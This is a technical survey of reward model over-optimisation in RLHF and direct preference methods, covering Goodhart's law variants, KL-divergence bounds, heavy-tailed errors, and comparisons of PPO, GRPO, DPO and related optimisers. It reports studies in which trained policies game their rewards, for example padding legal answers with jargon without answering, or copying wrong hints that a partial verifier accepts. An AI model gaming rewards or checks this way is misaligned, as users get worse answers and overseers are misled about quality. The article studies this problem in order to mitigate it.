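gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 samples lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the proxy reward rises by 3.55 and the gold reward by 1.77.

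Each extra point of proxy reward adds the same positive fraction of a point of gold reward, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise that stays within a narrow range. They conclude that their falling curves must come from a different kind of noise or from another cause.

Noise that is independent of a response's quality cannot push average quality below its starting level. A better response is always at least as likely to reach a given proxy score, so the responses that reach it are, on average, at least as good as the starting policy's. However, noise that occasionally takes extreme values can make average quality peak and then fall back towards the starting level.

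*Embedded Agency* suggests correcting for noise with Bayes' rule, which shrinks each score towards the average. This estimates quality more accurately, but it doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally noisy. In RLHF, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

### Responses unlike the training data

As training changes the policy, more of its answers fall outside the range of the reward model's training data, where the relation between score and quality may no longer hold. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues expect it to be the main cause of the decline they measured. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

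Optimisation raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates and lowers the probability of those it underrates. Errors on unfamiliar responses therefore don't cancel, and they matter more than they would if they affected the policy at random.

Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's responses are of a kind found in the reward model's training data, which it scores without error. Their rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 0.1% are of a kind missing from the training data. Their gold reward is −2, but the reward model gives them 6. The table shows what best-of-n selects.

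| n | Chance of selecting an unfamiliar response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

This reward model picks the better response in 99.8% of pairs drawn from the starting policy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the collapse.

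The coverage explanation fits the 2022 finding that larger reward models had a smaller b, the coefficient that bends the gold curve downwards. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a gradual improvement in robustness to unfamiliar responses. The evidence is indirect, because a smaller b means that quality declined more slowly but doesn't identify which responses the smaller models had scored too highly.

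### Features that stop predicting quality

A reward model can also learn a rule that works on its training data and fails when the policy exploits it. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a quality of 6L − L², and labellers have seen only answers of 100 and 200 words. Quality rises from 5 to 8 between those lengths, so a reward model that fits a straight line learns the score 3L + 2. Quality peaks at 9 at 300 words, where the learned score is 11, and falls to 0 at 600 words, where the learned score is 20.

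This example is also a failure of coverage, since nobody compared longer answers. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

Length may also predict quality without contributing to it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy can then add words that carry no information. The same can happen with a confident tone, since people who know the answer tend to sound sure, but a policy can learn to sound sure about anything. Gao and colleagues call this the causal form of Goodhart's law and expect it to behave much like noise, raising the score without improving the answer. Quality falls only if the feature itself does harm, for example when padding makes the answer hard to find.

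More comparisons of the same kind would not stop the reward model from favouring length, because in those data longer answers really are better. It would need comparisons in which the longer answer is no better, such as a padded answer against a concise one. Direct preference methods don't avoid the problem, since DPO can learn a preference for length directly from the comparisons.

### How much reward a given drift can buy

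There is also a limit on how far any reward, proxy or gold, can rise for a given KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, and Mroueh and Nitsure, in the conference version, show that if the reward has light tails under the reference policy, then

gain in expected reward ≤ s · √(2 · KL)

Light tails here means, roughly, that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

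The bound follows from the identity behind the exact solution of the RLHF objective. For any policy, the expected reward minus β · KL is at most β log Z. If we measure rewards from their average under the reference policy, the expected reward is the gain, and light tails ensure that log Z is at most s²/(2β²). Therefore

gain ≤ β · KL + s² / (2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = s/√(2 · KL), where it equals s · √(2 · KL).

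The same square root describes small changes to a policy, but this bound holds at any distance, and according to Mroueh, no optimiser can exceed it. With s = 1, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 points, and 8 nats allow at most 4. A reference policy that produces very high rewards more often can raise the bound.

The bound limits the gain but does not promise one. Mroueh also derives a limit for the gold reward on the assumption that the proxy overrates responses more and more as the policy drifts. If this overrating grows at least as fast as δ · KL, then

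gold gain ≤ s · √(2 · KL) − δ · KL

This has the same shape as the 2022 formula for best-of-n, d · (a − b · d), with a = s√2 and b = δ. Mroueh presents it as an explanation of the decline, but the decline follows from the assumption about overrating. The formula also uses divergences for two different policies, first the one trained on the proxy and then the one that would be optimal under the gold reward.

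### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound fails if the reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt). Z is then infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no optimal policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

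To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t. With probability c/t, the new policy gives a response whose error exceeds t, and otherwise it behaves like the reference policy. The proxy reward rises by roughly c or more, because c/t × t = c. If P(t) is the reference policy's probability of an error above t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log[1/P(t)]

For normally distributed errors, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence rises with t. For exponential tails, the logarithm grows like t, and the KL divergence levels off. For heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

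The table shows this calculation for P(t) = e^(−√t) and c = 10. The last column gives the square-root bound for a light-tailed gold reward with s = 1.

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.26 | 10.6 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.031 | 10.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.003 | 10.0 | 0.08 |

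The KL penalty barely affects a policy that makes an almost impossible response merely rare. The penalty averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so a rare response adds little to it. Such a policy leaves the gold reward unchanged if that reward is independent of the learned reward's error.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. At t = 1,000, the reference policy would produce a suitable response about once in 54 trillion samples, so PPO could reach such a response only through intermediate steps. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold the divergence at a target.

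Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that a different measure of drift restores a finite limit. They consider rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, where θ below 1 allows heavy tails. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] · log E[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α − 1)]

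where the average is over the policy's own responses. This averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so a huge increase in the probability of a rare response is expensive. For the three policies in the table, the order-2 divergence is about 22, 298 and 3,135 nats, so it rises while KL falls.

At a fixed Rényi divergence D, the gain in reward is at most of order D^(1/θ). For best-of-n, the limit is of order (log n)^(1/θ), because n samples rarely include anything much rarer than one in n. Applied to the proxy, these bounds limit how far errors can inflate the score, but they do not guarantee any improvement in the gold reward.

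### Which kind of error do reward models make?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas heavy tails would allow a large gain at a small divergence. The search covered a tiny part of possible text, so it could have missed more extreme scores. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and added heavy tails artificially for some experiments.

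Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the 2022 curves, although OpenAI's reward models may have differed from open ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. They conclude that the errors behind the 2022 decline probably depended on quality.

Their paper includes an example of such dependence. The gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of the average. For those mediocre responses, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Keeping only responses with a proxy score of at least 1 raises the average gold reward from 0 to 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers it to 0.32, because almost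 all scores that high come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. (At still higher cut-offs, the average climbs slowly towards 1, not back to 0 as the paper states.)

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality. The example shows that this assumption is important.

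### A policy that stops answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show how misleading features can change a policy's text. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. This hand-built score resembles a reward model that judges legal answers by their style. It is an extreme case because it ignores correctness from the start, while a learned reward model would probably give some credit for answering. The table gives results on 320 test questions.

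| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

On one question about a consumer contract, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about severability, the principle that one invalid clause does not void the rest of a contract, and never answered the question.

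Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as learned abstention. Their score does not penalise a missing answer, and they prove that never answering is optimal if a policy can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer. However, they had told the model to put its answer last and had limited responses to 256 tokens. The score rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in that limit, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say their single training run cannot distinguish the two explanations, but in both cases answers went missing because the score rewarded style.

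It is also unclear whether the trained policy could still reason about law. It gave only about 35 answers, too few to show that its accuracy had improved. On a smaller test set, accuracy among the answers given fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the second figure is based on only five answers. A score the team designed to detect empty legal style rose to 0.98 out of 1, but it depended mostly on length, so it could not settle the question.

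*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) reports the opposite distortion with two verifiable rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on correctness alone, it took 205 tokens to work out the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and correctly answered 4. When it was trained on both rewards, it answered 1 in eight tokens. A short guess always earns the brevity reward, but a worked solution earns the correctness reward only when it is right. Li and colleagues prove in a simplified model that GRPO converges on the more reliable reward when both have equal weight. A reward model that combines several qualities in one score could have the same weakness.

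### A verifier that checks only part of the answer

A verifier that checks only part of an answer can cause the same divergence without a learned reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one error in the first ten, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even though it was wrong.

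| Verifiable reward, test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five training runs showed the same pattern after only 320 sampled responses each. The "after" figures are averages over these runs.

The verifier gave correct answers and copied hints the same reward. Moya and colleagues identify two ways that training can then favour copied hints over correct answers. First, copied hints contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share reinforces them more strongly. Second, the same model weights produce every response, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also make copied hints more likely.

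In a simplified simulation, correctness rose throughout the run when the errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

The language-model experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit, but not that the model would have discovered this one through reinforcement learning alone, because the team had already taught it to copy hints during supervised fine-tuning. GRPO also ran without a KL penalty.

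Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect such errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted response were correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, the policy reached 95.2% correctness from the same starting point.

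## Do some optimisers over-optimise more than others?

PPO, GRPO and direct methods such as DPO can all train a policy past its best point, even though the direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The methods differ in how good the policy becomes before it declines, most clearly between online and offline training. There is much less evidence on how PPO, RLOO and GRPO compare, although GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is a reason to expect problems when the reward model is inaccurate.

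### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

A fair comparison needs two policies that have undergone the same amount of optimisation, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. KL divergence from the reference policy is the usual measure, but in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments it was far larger for PPO than for best-of-n, and some of that divergence may not have affected reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses once in 1,000 answers. This raises its KL divergence by log 1000, or 6.9 nats, but may not change the quality of its answers. On a plot of quality against KL divergence, this policy would seem to peak later than an otherwise identical one.

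Optimisers can also be compared by proxy reward, which brought the 2022 curves for PPO and best-of-n much closer together. This works only when both methods optimise against the same reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and its implicit reward changes with the policy, so it provides no common scale. The number of training steps is an even worse measure, because a method that takes larger steps moves the policy further in the same number of steps.

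The highest true quality that a run reaches is the safest basis for comparison because it does not depend on any of these scales. But a developer benefits from a high peak only by stopping training there, so the rate of decline afterwards also matters to anyone who cannot measure true quality during training.

### Direct methods without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC for over-optimisation. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, then trained them for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs, using seven values of β for each loss. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own, and used the win rate in place of a gold reward.

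With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs with a small β, which constrains the policy loosely, reached their best win rate after training on about 25% of the data. Their win rate then declined while the divergence kept rising.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimisation in DPO is overfitting to the training set, which is a different problem from exploiting a reward model. Memorising repeated examples, the simplest version of that explanation, cannot be why these policies got worse, because they declined before they had seen any preference pair twice.

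DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO drifted less at the same β and lost less quality. The likely reason is that only IPO's loss rises again once the two responses in a pair are far enough apart, so IPO pulls them back together when updates from other pairs have separated them too far. SLiC's loss goes flat instead, so it only stops pushing them apart. Since SLiC still drifted much as DPO did, stopping is apparently not enough to limit drift.

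Rafailov and colleagues found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · log d), fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which formula direct methods follow.

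Developers have to sample text from the policy and judge it to detect the decline, because the usual training statistics don't reveal it. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

A smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH dialogues found the same hump for DPO and SLiC. *RePO* (2025) reports a hump for another direct method with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but that hump appeared as training filtered out more of the preference pairs, not as KL divergence grew.

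### Where the probability goes

Direct methods can move probability to responses that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues showed this with a counterexample that uses a single comparison, and Rafailov and colleagues give another in which labellers disagree.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also makes them equally likely. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 reaches this minimum, and so does one with 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, even though it almost always gives C.

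To test whether training finds such policies, the team built a toy language with 27 possible sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. With all three losses, the two rated sequences could lose much of their probability to a few unrated ones. Repeated DPO runs moved the probability to different sequences, as one would expect if many policies minimise the loss equally well. The team chose a single pair, far less data than any real project uses, to exaggerate the effect.

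In language models, too, the preferred responses often become less likely during training. This is not in itself a warning sign, because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from that policy makes them less likely. In the TL;DR experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and fell only when their probability dropped further.

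A small β also increases the influence of errors about unrated text, which may help to explain the early decline. The optimal policy scores each possible next token as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the possible continuations, where r is the implicit reward. Suppose that one continuation in 100 wrongly has an implicit reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 1 the score is 0.02, close to the average reward. At β = 0.1 it is 0.54, so that one error strongly affects which token is chosen.

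### Does a larger policy over-optimise less?

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model did much worse than the larger ones. It drifted further from its reference policy, reached lower win rates and began to decline almost at once. It also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted a response's implicit reward best for the smallest model, and better under tight KL constraints than under looser ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL constraint learns the simplest feature first. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature responsible.

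This size effect seems to contradict the 2022 finding that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. One likely reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the policy but kept the reward model fixed. In a direct method, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so both shrink together. In the 2022 experiments, smaller reward models did lead to an earlier decline.

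A more recent result fits this explanation less well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia policies on TL;DR with Dr. GRPO and reward models built from Pythia 1B. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the final summaries to human-written ones 29% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter policy and 87% for a 6.9-billion-parameter one. The reward models were the same size, so the policy's size may matter in its own right. But the larger policy started from a win rate of 46%, its result comes from one run, and the two reward models learned from different labellers. The larger policy may also have drifted less by the end of training, and so not yet begun to decline.

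### The same loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed one confound by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy, and a proxy preference model chose the winners. The proxy was trained on the same fixed set, so neither version had extra information about preferences.

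The policies and proxies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, which was small even in 2024. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs in four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena. It also judged each policy's answers against those of a fixed strong policy.

Both versions over-optimised, improving and then declining as KL divergence grew. At a given divergence, the online version generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The online version did better even though the team used only one set of settings for it and tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline version.

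Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

Online training covers more varied responses. The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the same data. This policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs thoroughly hurt performance, though a slight shuffle did not. It seems to matter that each pair arrives while the policy still writes similar responses.

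The fixed datasets contain mediocre responses. Training instead on pairs written by the final online policy improved the offline policy only slightly over its starting point and left it far below the policy that wrote the pairs. Under DPO-style theory, the offline policy should outperform the source of its data, but the theory relies on that source being able to produce any response, which a finite dataset cannot guarantee.

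The proxy preference models ranked 70 to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies, used as classifiers, reached about 70% at most. But more accurate offline policies did not write better answers. Online policies wrote the best answers, even though they ranked the fixed pairs no better than chance. The proxy models became less accurate as the online policy drifted, which partly explains why online training also over-optimised.

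IPO can separate a preferred response from a rejected one by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The team therefore tried a loss that fine-tunes the policy on only the better of two responses. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. But training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap with this loss than with IPO.

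Increasing policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. Policies of 770 million and 3 billion parameters also peaked at a similar KL divergence, even in offline training, where the policy is also the reward model. This is further evidence that the implicit reward model alone does not explain the size effect. The comparison is rough because each policy's divergence is measured from its own starting point.

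Offline training did improve when each pair included at least one response from the starting policy. Such pairs, which resemble the first steps of an online run, worked better than pairs drawn entirely from later policies, even when those policies differed greatly in quality. The finding agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' later experiments, in which DPO caught up with GRPO once its pairs came from recent versions of the policy.

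### How GRPO amplifies small errors

Policy-gradient methods can differ in how strongly they react to the same responses and rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, scores of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 give advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, as would scores of 0, 1, −1 and 0. For the first set of scores, RLOO's advantages stay within about 0.013 of zero.

A difference of 0.01 may be real, or it may be an error of the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each score as true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, and the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.01 on another. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, true quality contributes a variance of 1.00 to the advantages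 on the two prompts together and errors contribute 0.02, a ratio of 50 to 1. With the division, the variance on each prompt is 1, and errors make up 1% of it on the first prompt and 99% on the second. Quality and error then have equal weight over the two prompts.

Random errors cancel over many prompts, so they mainly make GRPO learn more slowly. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies agents, derives a lower bound on this noise that is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Reward models also make systematic errors, which do not cancel. If a reward model slightly favours longer answers, the longest of four equally good answers tends to score highest. GRPO turns that slight preference into a full-sized update towards longer answers on every such prompt. The problem probably grows late in training, when a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike.

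The division matters much less when the spread of scores is similar on every prompt, because it then acts like a change of learning rate. It is also less harmful when the reward contains no errors. Li and colleagues found that removing the division made little difference on mathematics with verifiable rewards. With a learned reward and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Two variants that rewarded diversity also improved on AlpacaEval, but only one of them improved on Arena-Hard.

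These final win rates show that the division hurt, but not that over-optimisation was the reason. Image generation provides a more direct test. *GARDO* (2025) reports that removing the division from GRPO reduced reward hacking while the proxy reward stayed high, but the images still scored below the original model's on measures not used in training. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also attributes exaggerated advantages to the division, and recommends dropping prompts whose scores barely vary.

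Systematic bias can arise even without a learned reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards made it overestimate the advantage of extreme predictions, and the models became overconfident.

### Training on ranks

Group ordinal policy optimisation (GOPO) goes further than GRPO and discards the size of score differences altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, reason that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores should be more reliable than the distances between them. The best of G responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

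A_i = 2 − 4 · (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1)

With four responses, the advantages are always 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. The table shows the advantage each method gives the highest-scoring response.

| Scores in the group | RLOO | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.013 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 10, 0, 0, −1 | 10.33 | 1.72 | 2 |

Ignoring scale helps in the last row. If the score of 10 is a gross error, RLOO makes a huge update in the wrong direction, while GRPO and GOPO limit the size of the update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticises GRPO for giving such outliers disproportionately large advantages. Those advantages are large relative to others in the group, but RLOO's have the same imbalance and no upper limit. GRPO and GOPO do worst when scores are nearly tied. GOPO even gives different advantages to the two middle responses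 in the first row, which have identical scores.

Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries and chat, with public reward models and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two methods' answers after the same number of steps, and GOPO usually won 50 to 60% of the comparisons. GOPO also matched GRPO's best proxy reward on new prompts in about half the steps, and by then its answers were about as good as GRPO's final ones.

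GOPO may simply be changing the policy faster than GRPO. With eight responses, its squared advantages average 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so its updates are about 31% larger before any other adjustment. Its KL divergence also grows more steeply. For the 4-billion-parameter model on summaries, GOPO won 52 to 60% of comparisons in the first third of training but only 49 to 54% at the end, which is consistent with GRPO catching up. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO kept winning 54 to 58%, which is harder to explain by speed alone. Without longer runs and a comparison at equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward, these results do not show whether ranks reduce over-optimisation.

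### Head-to-head comparisons

Ono and colleagues most directly compare a direct method with a policy-gradient method on a gold reward. They trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with DPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Before preference training | Best during training | End of training |
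|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.7 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 15.7 | 55.8 | 21.0 |

Dr. GRPO reached a slightly higher peak than DPO but then lost almost all of its gain, while DPO lost 3 points. As Dr. GRPO's policy drifted, the reward model's accuracy on its responses fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Dr. GRPO is therefore slightly better if a developer can find the peak, but DPO is much better otherwise. The table doesn't report KL divergence for either method, so DPO may have lost less because its policy drifted less.

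An online method can reach a higher peak than an offline one and still end with a worse policy, which may help to reconcile conflicting results elsewhere. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that PPO did worse than DPO because it over-optimised severely, whereas well-tuned PPO usually came out ahead in the 2024 comparisons.

The collapse did not happen in every setting. With Qwen2.5-3B and a reward model of the same size, Dr. GRPO raised the win rate on TL;DR from 35.6% to 89.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it lowered the same model's win rate from 47.9% to 42.3%. Model and task affected the outcome at least as much as the choice between DPO and Dr. GRPO.

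Few studies appear to compare PPO, RLOO and GRPO by tracking a gold reward throughout training, and none of those cited here does. Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with RLOO, but only at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward.

In theory, PPO and RLOO should over-optimise to a similar degree. With PPO's λ set to 1 and small steps, both estimate the same gradient without bias, so with the same reward model they should follow similar paths on average. Lower values of λ would add the critic's errors to those of the reward model. GRPO should follow a different path because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group.

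The experiments by Ono and colleagues are relevant to part of this prediction, because Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. Neither removing the division nor using larger groups, which give a less noisy baseline, prevented the collapse. With 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, the final win rates were 26.2%, 21.0% and 23.2%, differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

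## What limits over-optimisation?

Developers can keep the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately, make the scores more conservative, retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new responses, or stop training when a separate judge finds that quality has peaked. The KL penalty is the most common remedy and needs the fewest resources, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Retraining on new comparisons addresses the cause more directly but requires more labelling.

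### Computing the KL penalty

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so optimisers estimate it from the tokens they sample. Let q be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. The two most common estimators are

k1 = −log q

k3 = q − 1 − log q

k1 and k3 both average to the true divergence, because q averages to 1 over the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true divergence is 0.020 nats. k1 returns 0.18 for A and −0.22 for B, while k3 returns 0.016 and 0.027. k3 is never negative and is much less noisy when the two policies are close.

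The KL estimate can go in the reward, where the optimiser subtracts it from the score as a fixed number, or in the loss, where the software differentiates it. According to *SeRL* (2025), RLOO and REINFORCE++ put k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient, because the software does not differentiate through the sampling of tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO and a verifiable reward. The table shows the results alongside the penalty's average gradient in the two-token example, where π(A) = σ(θ). A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a negative one pushes it further away.

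| Estimator and place | Gradient at π(A) = 0.6 | Gradient at π(A) = 0.9 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.097 | 0.198 | |
| k1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | stable |

When the k1 estimate of the KL divergence is added to the loss, its average gradient is E[∇ log π], which is zero. The term therefore adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model, and a larger β only adds more noise. Llama's training became unstable at three of the four values of β that Shah and colleagues tried.

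With k3 in the loss, the average gradient for a single token is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the standard objective penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref). This still restrains the policy, by penalising it for giving too little probability to tokens that the reference policy uses. With k3 in the reward, the gradient is that of KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which in the example pushes the policy away from the reference.

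Only placing k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that it also produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) considers a third estimator, k2 = (log q)²/2. Its average is wrong, but it gives the correct token-level gradient when placed in the loss. All of these estimators become biased when the samples come from an older policy.

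To reduce the noise in k1, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace the sampled log-ratio at each position with its average over all possible next tokens (*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). In the two-token example, this gives 0.020 whichever token the policy samples. With this estimator, training a model to write text with a given sentiment was steadier and more often reached the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

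### Fixed β, adaptive β and moving references

With a fixed β, the policy's drift depends on the scale of the rewards. For small policy changes, doubling the spread of the reward model's scores allows four times the divergence.

An adaptive scheme instead sets a target divergence, raising β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowering it when it is below. This removes the dependence on scale, but someone still has to choose the target, and the right one varies even between optimisers. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained the same policy against the same reward model with PPO and GRPO, without a KL penalty. The gold reward peaked at a divergence of 27 nats with PPO and 39 nats with GRPO.

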